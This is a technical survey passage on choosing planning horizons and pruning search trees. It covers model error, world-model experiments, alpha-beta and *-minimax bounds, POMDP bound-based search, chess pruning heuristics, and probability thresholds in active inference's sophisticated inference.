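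In a second experiment, Jiang and colleagues used an exact simulator but limited the search. A tree built from a limited sample of simulated runs is an inaccurate model even if the simulator is perfect. They used UCT, a planner that grows its tree by simulating many runs from the current situation, favouring actions that have done well so far. They tested it on RockSample, a benchmark in which a rover decides which rocks are worth collecting, and allowed 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 runs per decision. An intermediate depth gave the most reward in all three cases, and the best depth increased with the number of runs.

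The best horizon depends on how accurate the model is, and data from the current task is only one way to improve that accuracy. In *POMRL*, Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022) repeated the random-MDP experiment but mixed some correct prior knowledge into the estimated model. The more weight the prior knowledge had, the lower the loss and the longer the best horizon. They then studied an agent that faces a series of related tasks and starts without such knowledge. It mixes the average of its earlier models with the m new samples it has for each action in each state. After many tasks, the average gets a weight of about 1/(σ²m + 1), where σ measures how much the tasks differ. With σ = 0.1, that weight is 95 percent when m is 5 and 9 percent when m is 1,000. The agent can therefore plan further ahead in later tasks, even if it gets no more data per task.

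### When the agent cannot see the state

Lefebvre and Durand split the planning loss into bias and variance. Bias is the loss from using a short horizon with the true model, and variance is the further loss from planning with the estimated model. Their bound on the variance uses the structural measures from the previous section, value-function variation and action variation. If actions barely affect what happens next, a wrong model does little harm, for the same reason that a short horizon does little harm. The resulting bound is tighter than the 2015 one when the model is fairly accurate or γ is close to 1.

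Lefebvre and Durand also argue that partial observability favours shorter horizons. An agent that cannot tell some states apart has to treat them as an average, and averages differ less than the values being averaged. They prove that action variation is never larger for such an agent than for one that sees the state. Value-function variation also tends to be smaller, provided the agent's policy would still do well when evaluated on the true states.

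To test this, they took 10,000 random problems with 10 states and merged the states into 8, 6, 4, 2 or 1 distinguishable observations. The fewer observations the agent had, the lower the Blackwell discount factor tended to be, so a shorter horizon was enough to find the best policy. With a single observation, the agent only needed to consider immediate rewards. They also trained PPO agents to balance a pole on a cart. With exact sensors, the highest discount factor they tried, 0.98, worked best. With moderate sensor noise, a lower discount factor could do better, and with heavy noise none of them worked.

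In the running example, by contrast, the agent needs a two-step search because it can't see the hidden state and has to find out what it is. If it could see the state, it would take Safe or Risky immediately, and a one-step search would be enough. In the random problems, the agent acts on its latest observation alone and has no action like Inspect, so gathering information could not help. The result is therefore weak evidence about agents that keep a belief state and can act to improve it.

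### A different horizon for each state

A model can be accurate in some places and useless in others. A robot may predict its own movements well, for example, but not what happens when it hits a wall. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, let the horizon depend on the state. They start from a bound on how far the value of a policy, computed over H steps in the model, can be from the same calculation in the real world:

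error ≤ K × the sum over t = 0 to H − 1 of γ^(t+1) × the expected model error at step t

The model error at a state is the distance between the predicted and real distributions of next states. K is the most the estimated value can change per unit of distance between states.

The right-hand side is a discounted sum along a path, like the value of a policy. An agent can therefore learn it the same way, with model error in place of reward. The agent compares each real next state in its stored experience with the predicted one, then uses the Bellman recursion to estimate how much error builds up over 1, 2 or more steps from each state.

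The agent doesn't know K, so it cannot stop where the error gets too large. Xiao and colleagues instead average the value estimates for every horizon from 0 to a maximum, with weights proportional to exp(−accumulated error ÷ τ), where τ controls how sharply the weights fall. All horizons count equally where the model is perfect, and as its error grows, the weight shifts until nearly all of it is on horizon 0, which doesn't use the model.

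One test used a grid of four rooms and a model that was exact in three rooms and random in the fourth. A standard method with a fixed horizon failed to learn. The adaptive agent reduced its horizon to zero in the badly modelled room and learned faster than an agent without a model. The adaptive agent also did better than both alternatives at steering a point through mazes, using a model trained in a space without internal walls.

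The results were weaker when the agent had to learn its model along the way, as is more usual. The adaptive horizon alone gave no improvement, because the error estimates lagged behind the changing model. It helped only when the researchers also trained the model on just the half of the data with the smallest estimated errors. The best fixed horizon in these tests was a single step.

Xiao and colleagues use these horizons to compute training targets for a value function and leave tree search to future work. A tree search could use the same error estimates to stop early on branches that reach states the model predicts poorly and go deeper elsewhere.

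### Learned world models in 2026

World models are neural networks that learn to predict what will happen next, usually as a compact summary of the situation instead of raw images or sensor readings. *HaM-World* (2026) describes one for simulated robots. Its planner generates 128 random action sequences, scores them with the model, generates new ones similar to the best, and repeats this for six rounds. It replans after every step, and each score includes a learned estimate of the value of the final state.

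The planner normally looks 6 steps ahead. The researchers changed this horizon without retraining the model, and measured both the reward and the model's prediction error:

| Task | Reward at horizon 6 | Best horizon (reward) | Reward at horizon 20 | Error after 3 steps | Error after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 58.9 | 12 (63.6) | 61.7 | 0.77 | 7.30 |
| Cheetah | 184.4 | 14 (196.2) | 168.1 | 1.21 | 9.45 |
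| Reacher | 150.6 | 6 (150.6) | 126.0 | 1.28 | 14.05 |
| Finger | 254.0 | 6 (254.0) | 36.0 | 0.72 | 11.55 |

The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. At 20 steps, the reward was lower than at 6 on every task except Cartpole, and on Finger it fell by 86 percent. Planning also took 3.2 to 4.6 times as long. The pattern broadly fits compounding error, since Reacher and Finger, the two tasks on which a horizon longer than 6 never helped, have the largest errors after 20 steps.

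But the planner had 128 candidate sequences at every horizon. A 20-step sequence has more than three times as many actions as a 6-step one, so 128 candidates cover the possibilities far less well. Some of the decline may come from a weaker search, as in the UCT experiment, but the measurements don't show how much.

### A failure that looked like a depth problem

LeWorldModel, another world model, plans from images. In its simplest test, TwoRoom, an agent has to reach a position in an arena of two rooms joined by a door. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, reimplemented the model and took goals from recorded episodes. The agent reached 94 percent of goals recorded 25 steps after the start but only 26 percent of those recorded 100 steps after it, even when allowed three times as many steps.

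Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, found that the model's predictions were still good well beyond the planner's horizon, which is evidence against compounding error as the explanation. The planner looked 25 steps ahead for both near and distant goals. At 25 steps, the prediction error was 9 percent of the error from assuming that nothing moves, and at 75 steps it was 19 percent.

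The fault was in the planner's leaf value, the score it gave the end of each plan. This score was the squared distance between the model's summary of the predicted final state and its summary of the goal. It rose with true distance for nearby states, levelled off at about 80 units, and fell slightly at distances above about 120. When the goal was far away, a plan that moved further from it could therefore get a better (lower) score. In 26 of the 37 failures on distant goals, the final state was further from the goal than the starting state.

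Singh replaced the score but kept the same model and search depth. The new score came from a small network trained on pairs of frames from recorded episodes to estimate the number of steps between them. With this score, the agent reached 98 percent of the goals at both distances. With a score based on straight-line distance between positions, it reached 88 percent of the distant goals. The step-count network was worse at estimating straight-line distance, but it gave higher estimates for positions on opposite sides of the wall, where the agent has to go through the door.

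The experiment used one simple environment, with 50 goals per test and one training run per model. Its search depth never changed, so it doesn't show that a deeper search would have been safe. Singh measured prediction error on recorded actions, and a planner that searches for high scores may find action sequences that the model predicts less accurately. The experiment does show that a planner can fail at long range even when its model is accurate to the full search depth.

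Model accuracy still mattered for the repair. On the weights released by LeWorldModel's original developers, whose one-step predictions were less accurate, the step-count score raised success on distant goals from 14 percent to only 34 percent, while the straight-line score reached 70 percent. The step-count network was unreliable on predicted states that didn't resemble real ones, and the straight-line score was less affected by them.

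### Choosing a horizon by tuning

People often choose a horizon by trying several and keeping the best. Jiang and colleagues tested a way to do this with recorded data alone. They split the data into three parts, estimated a model from two of them, and planned in it with each candidate γ. They then used γₑ to score the resulting policies in a model estimated from the remaining part. They repeated this with each part held out in turn and chose the γ with the best average score. Across 10,000 random problems, this method performed close to the best fixed γ at every amount of data, whereas fixed values of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.99 each did badly at some amounts. The method is biased because a model estimated from a small sample contains less randomness than the real problem, which can make short-sighted policies look better than they are.

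Tuning finds a horizon that suits the current model, search budget and leaf values, but it doesn't show which of them limits the planner. Someone who tuned only the horizon in TwoRoom might have improved on 26 percent without discovering that the score was wrong. The tuned horizon also becomes outdated, because a horizon chosen when data was scarce will be too short once the model improves.

Choosing a model by its prediction error can mislead in the same way. Singh tested three versions of LeWorldModel, and the one with the largest one-step error reached 80 percent of distant goals under the original score, while the other two reached 26 and 14 percent. Its summaries happened to keep distances in a more usable order.

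A more direct test is whether the model ranks plans correctly. *HaM-World* gave two models the same 64 action sequences in each of 600 simulated situations, then compared their rankings with the results of running every sequence in the simulator. Its own model ranked the best sequence first 33 percent of the time, against 15 percent for an earlier system, TD-MPC2, and acting on its choices earned more reward. Repeating the test at several horizons would help show whether poor plans come from a model that gets worse with depth or from a search that tries too few candidates, because the models rank a fixed list and do no searching.

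## Cuts that cannot change the chosen action

Exact pruning adds no error, because the agent drops a branch only when bounds on value prove that the branch cannot change the chosen action. Programmers first used such proofs in two-player games.

### Alpha-beta pruning

In a game like chess, the program chooses the move with the highest value on its own turns and assumes the opponent will choose the reply with the lowest value for the program.

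Ballard (1983), in *The *-Minimax Search Procedure for Trees Containing Chance Nodes*, gives a small example. The program has calculated that move a is worth 4, and then finds that the opponent's reply x to move b would hold the program to 3. Because the opponent can choose x, b is worth at most 3, whatever the other replies are worth. The program can therefore drop b without examining those replies, which may have thousands of positions under them.

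Alpha-beta pruning applies this reasoning throughout the tree by carrying two numbers down each branch. Alpha is the highest value the program can already guarantee elsewhere, and beta is the lowest value the opponent can already hold the program to. Once the search shows that a position is worth at most alpha or at least beta, the program stops searching there, because one of the players has an alternative at least as good. The program still chooses a move as good as the one a full search would find.

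How many positions alpha-beta skips depends on the order in which the program tries moves. With 36 moves per position, a full four-ply search scores about 1.7 million final positions. Alpha-beta scores about 2,600 if the program always tries the best move first, but skips none in the worst order.

### Adding chance

In alpha-beta, one reply is enough to refute a move because the opponent can choose that reply. Chance outcomes aren't chosen, so an action with one terrible outcome may still be good on average. Ballard therefore extended alpha-beta to trees with chance nodes by bounding the average. His method, *-minimax (pronounced "star-minimax"), works only if the program has lower and upper limits on the value of any position.

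Suppose that all values lie between −10 and 10, and that the agent has an action that guarantees 2. It starts on another action, whose first outcome has probability 0.5 and turns out to be worth −8. Even if everything else about that action goes as well as possible, it is worth at most

0.5 × (−8) + 0.5 × 10 = 1

The agent can drop it without searching the remaining outcomes. Lanctot, Saffidine and colleagues (2013), in *Monte Carlo *-Minimax Search*, write the general bounds for an action whose unsearched outcomes have total probability m:

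lower bound = Σ (probability × value of each searched outcome) + m × lowest possible value

upper bound = Σ (probability × value of each searched outcome) + m × highest possible value

The agent doesn't need the exact figure of −8. Since 0.5 × (−6) + 0.5 × 10 = 2, the action can beat the alternative only if its first outcome is worth more than −6. The agent can pass −6 down as the new alpha and stop searching beneath that outcome once it establishes that the value is −6 or less. A cut deep in the tree can also trigger cuts at the levels above it before the program scores another leaf. Ballard notes that this cannot happen in ordinary alpha-beta.

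Searching likely outcomes first often helps, because they narrow the bounds most. But an unlikely outcome may have such an extreme value that searching it first allows a cut sooner, and Ballard leaves the best order to be worked out for each game.

Ballard measured the savings on artificial trees with a move, a chance event and a reply, each with 20 branches. With moves in random order, the basic procedure, Star1, evaluated 80 percent of the leaves, and an improved version, Star2, evaluated 42 percent. When the best moves came first, Star2 evaluated about 9 percent. Star2 begins by looking at a single reply under each chance outcome, which is enough to put an upper bound on a position where the opponent is to move.

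That trick is of little use to a single agent planning under uncertainty. The agent itself moves after each outcome, so looking at one action gives only a lower bound on the outcome's value, because another action might be better. To prove that an action is bad, the agent needs an upper bound on the value of everything it could do afterwards, and that bound has to come from another source.

*-minimax was not widely adopted after these early experiments, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), although Lanctot and colleagues later had good results combining it with sampling. Their programs draw a few outcomes at each chance node and apply Ballard's cuts to the smaller tree. Star1's cuts do not change the value that a search of the sampled tree returns, so any error comes from the sampling.

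### Bounds on belief states

Ross and colleagues describe how to apply the same idea when the agent cannot see the state. The agent stores a lower and an upper bound for every belief in the tree. At the leaves it uses bounds that are quick to compute in advance, and it propagates them back to the root with the same recursion it would use for values. It can discard any action whose upper bound is below another action's lower bound.

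The value of any policy the agent could follow is a lower bound on the optimal value, because the best policy is at least as good. The simplest choice is a blind policy, which takes the same action at every step whatever the agent observes. Assuming that the agent will see the hidden state from then on gives an upper bound. Extra information can't make an optimal agent worse off, so its value in that easier problem is at least as high as the true value.

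With these simple bounds, a one-step search solves the Safe/Risky/Inspect problem. After good news, always taking Risky yields 10, and an agent that could see the state would get no more than that. After bad news, always taking Safe yields 1, which is also the most that such an agent could get. The two bounds therefore agree at both leaves, and the search finds that Inspect is worth exactly 8.55. A one-step search that valued its leaves at zero picked Safe. In larger problems the bounds rarely agree so soon, and the agent has to search deeper until they do.

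Ross and colleagues also explain why the order of search matters. One planner, RTBSS, searches the actions at each belief in descending order of their upper bounds. Once it can discard one action, it can discard all the remaining ones, since their upper bounds are no higher. It still has to search every outcome, however unlikely, of the actions it keeps.

*Heuristic Search Value Iteration for POMDPs* (Smith and Simmons, 2012) describes an algorithm, HSVI, that uses the bounds to choose where to search next. At each belief it follows the action with the highest upper bound. If that action isn't the best one, more searching will eventually push its upper bound below another action's. Following the action with the highest lower bound could mean searching a mediocre action forever, because more searching can only raise its lower bound.

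HSVI then picks an outcome. The gap between the bounds on an action is

gap(action) = γ × Σₒ P(o) × gap(belief after o)

An outcome adds to the uncertainty about an action in proportion to its probability and to the gap between the upper and lower bounds on its value. HSVI subtracts the gap allowed at that depth from each outcome's gap, weights the result by the outcome's probability, and explores the outcome with the largest result. It stops when the gap at the root falls to a target ε, which guarantees that the policy it returns is worth at most ε less than the best one.

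These guarantees depend on the bounds staying valid as the search updates them. Smith and Simmons prove that the bounds stay valid for discounted problems. *Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives* (2024) proves the same for undiscounted problems in which the agent tries to maximise its chance of reaching a goal.

### When the agent can ignore an outcome

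The same bounds show how much of the tree an agent can leave unsearched. Suppose the outcomes it has not searched under an action have total probability m. If the agent counts each of them at the lowest possible value, it gets the action's lower bound. The missing outcomes could raise the action's value above that by at most

m × (highest possible value − lowest possible value)

The agent can safely discard the action if this product is smaller than the gap between the action's lower bound and the value that another action guarantees. In the example with values from −10 to 10, the lower bound is −4 − 5 = −9, which is 11 below the guaranteed value of 2. The product is 0.5 × 20 = 10, so the cut is safe.

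If the missing outcomes belong to the action that looks best, the agent counts them at the highest possible value instead, so they could lower that action's total by at most the same product. When both actions have missing outcomes, the agent adds the two products and compares the sum with the gap.

In the Safe/Risky/Inspect problem, suppose the agent searches Risky's good result and skips the bad one, which has probability 0.05. Payoffs range from −1000 to 10, so the skipped result leaves Risky's value uncertain by 0.05 × 1010 = 50.5. That is more than the largest gap between any two actions, which is 49.05, since their true values are 8.55, 1 and −40.5. The agent knows only that Risky's value lies between −40.5 and 10, so Risky could be the best action or the worst.

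The agent could safely ignore the bad result only if it were far less likely. If the bad result has probability p, Risky is worth 10 − 1010p and Inspect is worth 9 − 9p. An agent that ignores the bad result takes Risky, which is the right choice only if p is below 1/1001. That is about 60 times smaller than the threshold of 1/16 that Friston and colleagues suggest, which does not depend on payoffs.

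The agent can often ignore more if it uses separate bounds for each belief instead of one range for the whole problem. After bad news from Inspect, it can still take Safe, so its situation is worth between 1 and 10. If it skips that outcome, it still knows that Inspect is worth between 8.55 and 9, because the outcome's probability times the width of its range is only 0.05 × 9 = 0.45. Skipping the bad state is harmless here, but it would be ruinous under Risky, even though the probability is the same 5 percent.

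Barenboim and Indelman (2023), in *Online POMDP Planning with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees*, turn this kind of reasoning into a planner. It searches a subset of states and outcomes, and assumes that every path it has left out could have the best or the worst possible value. If no reward is larger than Rmax in either direction, skipping outcomes changes the value of a policy by at most

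Rmax × the sum over future steps of (1 − the probability of the paths kept up to that step)

Small omissions add up because skipping an early outcome also removes everything after it. An agent that drops 5 percent of the probability at each step keeps only 60 percent of it after ten steps. If each reward is between −1 and 1, its estimate of the total reward over those ten steps could be wrong by about 2.4.

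The planner discards an action when its interval lies entirely below another action's, and it can end the search once only one action is left at the root, even if much of the tree is unexplored. Barenboim and Indelman contrast this with popular planners that rely on random simulations, such as POMCP, which allocates simulations by a bandit rule and never rules an action out for certain. Their guarantee bounds the planner's error no matter how it chooses which outcomes to search, so the planner can sample them in any convenient way.

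### What the bounds require

Exact cuts need finite limits on how much an outcome can be worth. In the *-minimax example, the agent dropped an action worth at most 1. If the other outcome could have been worth 20 instead of 10, the action might have been worth 6, and dropping it could have been a mistake. With no upper limit, the agent could not drop an action until it had searched every outcome.

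Safe limits on values are easy to find in discounted problems, but they can be too wide to be useful. If values range from 0 to 100, as in the earlier example with γ = 0.99, an agent can leave out only about 1 percent of the outcome probability and still distinguish two actions whose values differ by 1.

The probabilities must be right as well. If the outcome worth −8 really has probability 0.4, the action's upper bound is 0.4 × (−8) + 0.6 × 10 = 2.8, and the agent can no longer discard the action in favour of one worth 2. Barenboim and Indelman's method needs the exact probabilities of starting states, transitions and outcomes, so a simulator that only produces samples is not enough.

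*DESPOT* (Ye, Somani and colleagues, 2016) presents a planner, also called DESPOT, whose cuts can be exact for a sampled tree but wrong for the real problem. The planner draws K random scenarios, each of which fixes the starting state and all later chance events. Its tree keeps every action but only the outcomes that occur in some scenario, so a tree of depth D has on the order of |A|^D × K nodes instead of (|A| × |O|)^D. The planner searches this tree with upper and lower bounds and subtracts a penalty for large policies to reduce overfitting to the sampled scenarios. It stops expanding a branch when the share of scenarios passing through an earlier node, multiplied by the discounted gap between that node's bounds, is too small to outweigh the penalty. Ye and colleagues prove that the search can still find the best penalised policy in the sampled tree with this pruning.

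That proof does not cover outcomes missing from the sample. With 20 scenarios, there is a 36 percent chance that none contains Risky's bad result. Risky then appears to be worth 10, Inspect 9 and Safe 1, so an agent using sound bounds would discard the other two actions and take Risky. With 500 scenarios, which Ye and colleagues found can work well even in some large problems, the chance of missing the bad result is less than one in 100 billion. But if a disaster has a probability of 1 in 10,000, 95 percent of samples that size would miss it. Ye and colleagues' guarantees for the real problem hold only with high probability and allow for an error that shrinks as the number of scenarios grows.

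### Shortcuts from chess

Chess programs also use cuts that resemble alpha-beta cuts but rely on assumptions that usually hold in chess. The best known is null-move pruning. The program lets the side to move pass, which the rules of chess forbid, and searches the resulting position to a reduced depth. If that side still scores at least beta, the program assumes that some legal move would do at least as well and stops searching the position.

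The cut would be exact if passing were never better than the best legal move and if the shallower search gave the right value. David-Tabibi and Netanyahu (2008), in *Verified Null-Move Pruning*, discuss how each condition can fail. The first fails in zugzwang, where every legal move makes the player's position worse, so the player would rather pass. The value of passing is then an upper bound on the position's value, but the program treats it as a lower bound. Zugzwang is rare in the middle of a game but common in endgames with only kings and pawns, where programs usually switch null-move pruning off. The second condition can fail because the shallower search brings back the horizon effect.

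David-Tabibi and Netanyahu tested the method on 434 positions in which one side can force checkmate in four moves. The program found 433 of the mates when it reduced the depth by one ply, 385 with a reduction of two plies, and 379 with three. The researchers had left out positions in which either side had only a king and pawns, so the missed mates probably resulted more from the reduced depth than from zugzwang.

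Their remedy is to check the cut before making it. When the null-move search reaches beta, the program reduces the remaining depth by one ply and keeps searching, using ordinary null-move pruning further down. If no real move reaches beta, it treats the position as a zugzwang and searches it again at the original depth. With a three-ply reduction, this version found 431 of the 434 mates. On 869 middlegame positions searched to 11 plies, it examined about half as many nodes as the standard method with a two-ply reduction, and it beat that method by 68.5 to 31.5 in a 100-game match.

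Even the unchecked version is usually worth the risk in chess. David-Tabibi and Netanyahu note that programs using cuts of this kind had won every computer world championship since 1992, because the time they saved let them search deeper than programs that pruned only when it was safe. This evidence covers only chess, so a planner in another domain would have to test whether passing is usually bad there too.

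Late move reductions rely on move ordering. The program sorts the available moves so that promising ones, such as captures, come first, then searches the first few to full depth and the rest less deeply. If a late move does surprisingly well in the shallow search, the program searches it again at full depth. This second search catches moves that the shallow search overrated, but not good moves that it underrated, because the program doesn't search those again.

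Inspect is such a move. Suppose an agent with a two-step search and leaf values of zero tries Safe first and finds it is worth 1. If it then searches Inspect only one step deep, it gets −1, as the one-step search did. Since that is below 1, it never searches Inspect to the full two steps, and it picks Safe.

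## Sophisticated inference: cutting actions and outcomes by probability

The exact cuts in the previous section need limits on an outcome's possible value. Sophisticated inference, an algorithm by Friston and colleagues, cuts by probability alone. It stops searching beneath outcomes that are unlikely under the model and beneath actions that the agent is unlikely to take. The algorithm comes from active inference, which treats choosing an action as inference. The agent works out a probability for each action and usually takes the most probable one. "Sophisticated" is an economist's term for having beliefs about beliefs. Here it means that the agent predicts what it will believe after each outcome, as any planner that searches belief states does.

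### Expected free energy

Active inference agents minimise expected free energy, G, instead of maximising reward. The agent's preferences are a probability distribution C over outcomes, with higher probabilities for the outcomes it prefers more. If the natural logarithms of two of these probabilities differ by 3, the agent prefers one outcome to the other by about 20 to 1.

For an action a, let Q(o) and Q(s) be the probabilities the agent predicts for each outcome and each hidden state after taking it. Then:

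G(a) = risk + ambiguity

risk = Σₒ Q(o) × ln(Q(o) ÷ C(o))

ambiguity = Σₛ Q(s) × H(s)

Risk measures how far the predicted outcomes are from the preferred ones, and it is zero when the two distributions match. H(s) is the entropy of the outcomes in state s, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when the outcome is certain and about 0.69 for a fair coin toss. Ambiguity is therefore high when the agent expects to be in states where its observations are noisy, and it can be reduced by, for example, switching on a light in a dark room.

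The same quantity can be split differently, which makes it easier to compare with reward:

−G(a) = Σₒ Q(o) × ln C(o) + information gain

The first term works like expected reward, with log preferences as the rewards. The second comes from the difference between the agent's total uncertainty about the outcome, which is part of the risk, and the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the hidden state, which is the ambiguity. This difference is how much the agent expects to learn about the hidden state from the outcome. Friston and colleagues also give a version with preferences over hidden states, and another with an extra term, novelty, for information about the model's parameters.

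Although G rewards information directly, a one-step search still picks Safe in the Safe/Risky/Inspect problem. With rewards as log preferences, Inspect's information gain is only 0.20, because an agent that is already 95 percent sure of the state has little uncertainty left to remove. A one-step search values Inspect at −0.80 and Safe at 1, whereas a full two-step search values Inspect at about 8.75.

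### The recursion

Sophisticated inference adds the later steps by recursion. Write G₁(b, a) for the risk and ambiguity of action a at belief b, and b′ for the updated belief after outcome o. Then:

G(b, a) = G₁(b, a) + Σₒ Q(o) × Σ P(a′ | b′) × G(b′, a′), where the inner sum runs over the next actions a′

P(a | b) = exp(−β G(b, a)) ÷ the sum of exp(−β G(b, a″)) over all actions a″

The second line is a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The precision β sets how strongly these probabilities favour the better action. Friston and colleagues use β = 1. Some of their equations omit the minus sign from the softmax, though lower values of G are better throughout.

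The recursion resembles Bellman's equation, but it averages over all the next actions, weighted by the probability of taking each, instead of using only the best. If one action is clearly better than the rest, the average is close to the maximum.

These action probabilities make the second kind of cut possible. A planner that works only with values assigns no probabilities to its own future actions, so it cannot cut them with a probability threshold.

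### One expansion, step by step

*Validating Sophisticated Inference (SI) Planning Algorithm using the T-Maze Task*, a tutorial for the active inference library pymdp, has an example small enough to work through by hand. A simulated rat starts at the centre of a maze. A reward is in the left or right arm with equal probability, and a punishment is in the other. A cue in the bottom arm correctly indicates the reward's side 95 percent of the time. The rat can move from any place to any other. Its log preferences are 2 for the reward, −6 for the punishment and 0 for everything else, and its precision is 3.

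The rat first predicts the result of each action and scores it one step ahead:

| Action | Expected log preference | Information gain | −G₁ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the centre | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Go to the left arm | −2 | 0.69 | −1.31 | 0.004 |
| Go to the right arm | −2 | 0.69 | −1.31 | 0.004 |
| Go to the cue | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.81 |

With an action threshold of 1/16 (0.0625), the rat would prune the actions of entering either arm here and search deeper only from staying put and going to the cue.

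For each action it keeps, the rat lists the possible outcomes. The cue can point left or right, each with probability 0.5, so both outcomes pass the threshold. The rat then updates its belief for each outcome. If the cue points left, the rat assigns a probability of 0.95 to the reward being on the left.

The rat then scores its next actions from that new belief. The left arm has an expected log preference of 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × (−6) = 1.6 and an information gain of 0.20, so it scores 1.80. Visiting the cue again scores 0.12, the centre 0 and the right arm −5.40. The softmax gives the left arm a probability of 0.99, so if the search went deeper, the rat would drop the other three actions here.

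Once the search reaches the planning horizon, the rat averages the values back up the tree. The second step after the cue is worth 1.78 on average, whichever way the cue points, so going to the cue is worth 0.49 + 1.78 = 2.27. Staying at the centre is worth 0.39, because the rat would face the same choice again with one step fewer. In a search without cuts, each arm is worth 0.68, so dropping the arms early doesn't change the choice.

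The tutorial switches all pruning off, and its rat goes to the cue with probability 0.98. The standard active inference planner in pymdp, which scores fixed sequences of two actions, gives the cue a probability of 0.81, the same as the one-step search. The standard planner does not update its belief partway through a sequence, so in this maze its second step scores the same whatever the first step was and does not affect the choice of first action.

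With a third planning step, the outcome threshold would apply. After following the cue to the left arm, the rat would find a punishment with probability 0.05. This is below the threshold of 1/16, so the rat would not plan what to do after that outcome. The punishment would still count towards the action's score, because the rat scores an action over all its outcomes before it drops any of them.

Friston and colleagues simplify this procedure in their simulations. They branch on each sufficiently probable hidden state instead of each outcome, and use the whole distribution of outcomes that the state would produce.

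### The argument for a probability threshold

Friston and colleagues argue that an agent needs to evaluate only the paths it has a real chance of following. The recursion partly supports this because it averages over both outcomes and actions. A branch's contribution to the root's score is its value multiplied by the probability of reaching it, so an improbable branch usually contributes little.

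An improbable branch can still matter if its value is extreme, as with Risky's bad result. With a threshold of 1/16, the agent would also stop searching after bad news from the inspection, because that news has a probability of only 0.05. The next section covers the errors this can cause. A later section covers a further problem with pruning actions, which is that the agent computes an action's probability before searching beneath it.

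Friston and colleagues don't make clear whether the threshold applies to each step or to the whole path. They describe a restriction on outcomes "for any given action at any point in the future", which suggests single steps. Elsewhere they write that searches over paths stopped once the predictive probability fell below 1/16, and this probability could be the product of all the probabilities along the path.

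Whether the threshold applies to single steps or to whole paths makes a large difference. Suppose every action has two equally likely outcomes. If the threshold applies to single steps, the search drops no outcomes, and five steps produce 32 outcome sequences for every sequence of actions. If it applies to whole paths, each sequence has a probability of 1/32 after five steps, which is below the threshold, so the search has to stop. In general, a whole-path threshold keeps at most 16 outcome sequences for any fixed sequence of actions, because their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. A single-step threshold allows up to 16 outcomes at every step, so the number of sequences can grow exponentially with depth.

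### What the simulations showed

Friston and colleagues' original T-maze simulations ran for 32 trials of two moves each. After the first few trials the reward was always on the left, so the rat could eventually learn to skip the cue. A rat that planned two moves ahead confidently went to the cue at first, and from trial 16 went straight to the reward. A rat that planned one move ahead behaved similarly but was less confident and switched at trial 10. On this version of the task, the deeper search took longer to stop gathering information it no longer needed.

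A third rat planned one move ahead and considered only its preferences, placing no value on information. It found the centre, where it started, and the cue equally attractive. When it happened to visit the cue, it used what it learned, but on some trials it stayed at the centre and gained nothing.

The deeper search helped when Friston and colleagues made the cue slightly unpleasant, with a penalty of 1. The two-step rat still visited the cue and switched to the reward at trial 12. The one-step rat never left the centre, so it avoided every punishment but missed every reward, much as the one-step agent in the running example chooses Safe.

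The paper's second problem was an 8×8 grid in which some squares give a mild shock. The rat prefers squares close to a target at the centre and can move one step in any direction or stay put. In one set of runs, it knew where the shocks were. With a planning horizon of one or three steps, it got stuck on the far side of a barrier of shock squares next to the target. Every short route looked worse than staying put, because the search ended before the route reached squares closer to the target. With a horizon of four, the rat moved away from the target for part of the route and reached it by the shortest path, in eight moves.

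Friston and colleagues then removed the rat's knowledge of the shocks and its preference for the centre, which left the novelty term as its only reason to move. In 64 moves it visited nearly every square. When they removed the novelty term as well, the rat returned to its starting square after one move and stayed there. They then restored the preference for the centre and gave the rat five attempts of eight moves each, with a horizon of four. Within four attempts it had learned enough of the maze to plan the shortest path, and it explored only the parts it needed.

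### How much the thresholds saved

With five actions and 64 locations, the grid maze has 5 × 64 = 320 possible branches per step. That makes about 10^10 paths at a depth of four and 10^15 at a depth of six. Friston and colleagues report that their search usually evaluated only several hundred paths, in a few hundred milliseconds on a personal computer.

Much of this reduction does not depend on the threshold of 1/16. The count of 10^10 includes all 64 locations as possible results of every move, but a rat that knows where it is and moves reliably can end up in only one location per action. That leaves 5⁴ = 625 paths at a depth of four. Skipping only impossible outcomes would thus cut the search from billions of paths to hundreds without changing the average, because the skipped branches have zero probability. At a depth of six, 15,625 paths would remain, so getting down to several hundred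 would require dropping actions as well.

The saving would be smaller if the results of actions were less predictable. If each of the five moves had four equally likely results, every result would pass a single-step threshold of 1/16, and four steps would produce (5 × 4)⁴ = 160,000 paths before the agent dropped any actions. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that a small search requires fairly precise beliefs about the current state and about what each action does. They describe their test cases as "rather trivial problems" and suggest that larger ones would need models that split into separate parts or work on several timescales.

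The experiments also do not compare searches with and without the thresholds. They show that a pruned search can solve two small mazes and that depth matters in both, but they do not measure how often the thresholds would lead to a worse action.

### The thresholds in software

pymdp's *Sophisticated Inference Planning* lists the planner's adjustable settings. The thresholds for actions and outcomes both default to 1/16. The planner looks up to five steps ahead and reserves memory for at most 5,000 nodes, with no more than ten children per node. It can also end the whole search early once the agent is sure enough of its first action. A later section covers this rule along with the other stopping rules.

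The node limit also cuts the tree. With three actions and two outcomes per action, a full tree of depth five has 9,330 outcome nodes, not counting action nodes. Even in a problem this small, a search to the default horizon would therefore exceed the limit unless the thresholds removed much of the tree.

Pruned branches receive a penalty of 512. If an action's expected free energy is 512 higher than another's, the softmax at a precision of 1 makes it less likely by a factor of about 10^222. In practice the agent will never choose it, however good the results beneath it might have been. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) describes the same method for planners that score fixed sequences. When a sequence's running total becomes much worse than the best one so far, the planner assigns it an arbitrarily high score and moves on.

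The number of actions the agent keeps depends on the precision β, which pymdp calls gamma and sets to 1 by default. With two actions, the worse one falls below 1/16 when its expected free energy is more than ln 15 ÷ β higher, which is 2.7 at a precision of 1 and 0.9 at a precision of 3. In the T-maze example, the two arms each had a probability of 0.004 at the start. With a precision of 1, each would have had 0.085, and the agent would have kept both. The threshold therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed difference in expected free energy. Doubling every preference and every information gain would have the same effect as doubling the precision, and the agent would drop more actions.

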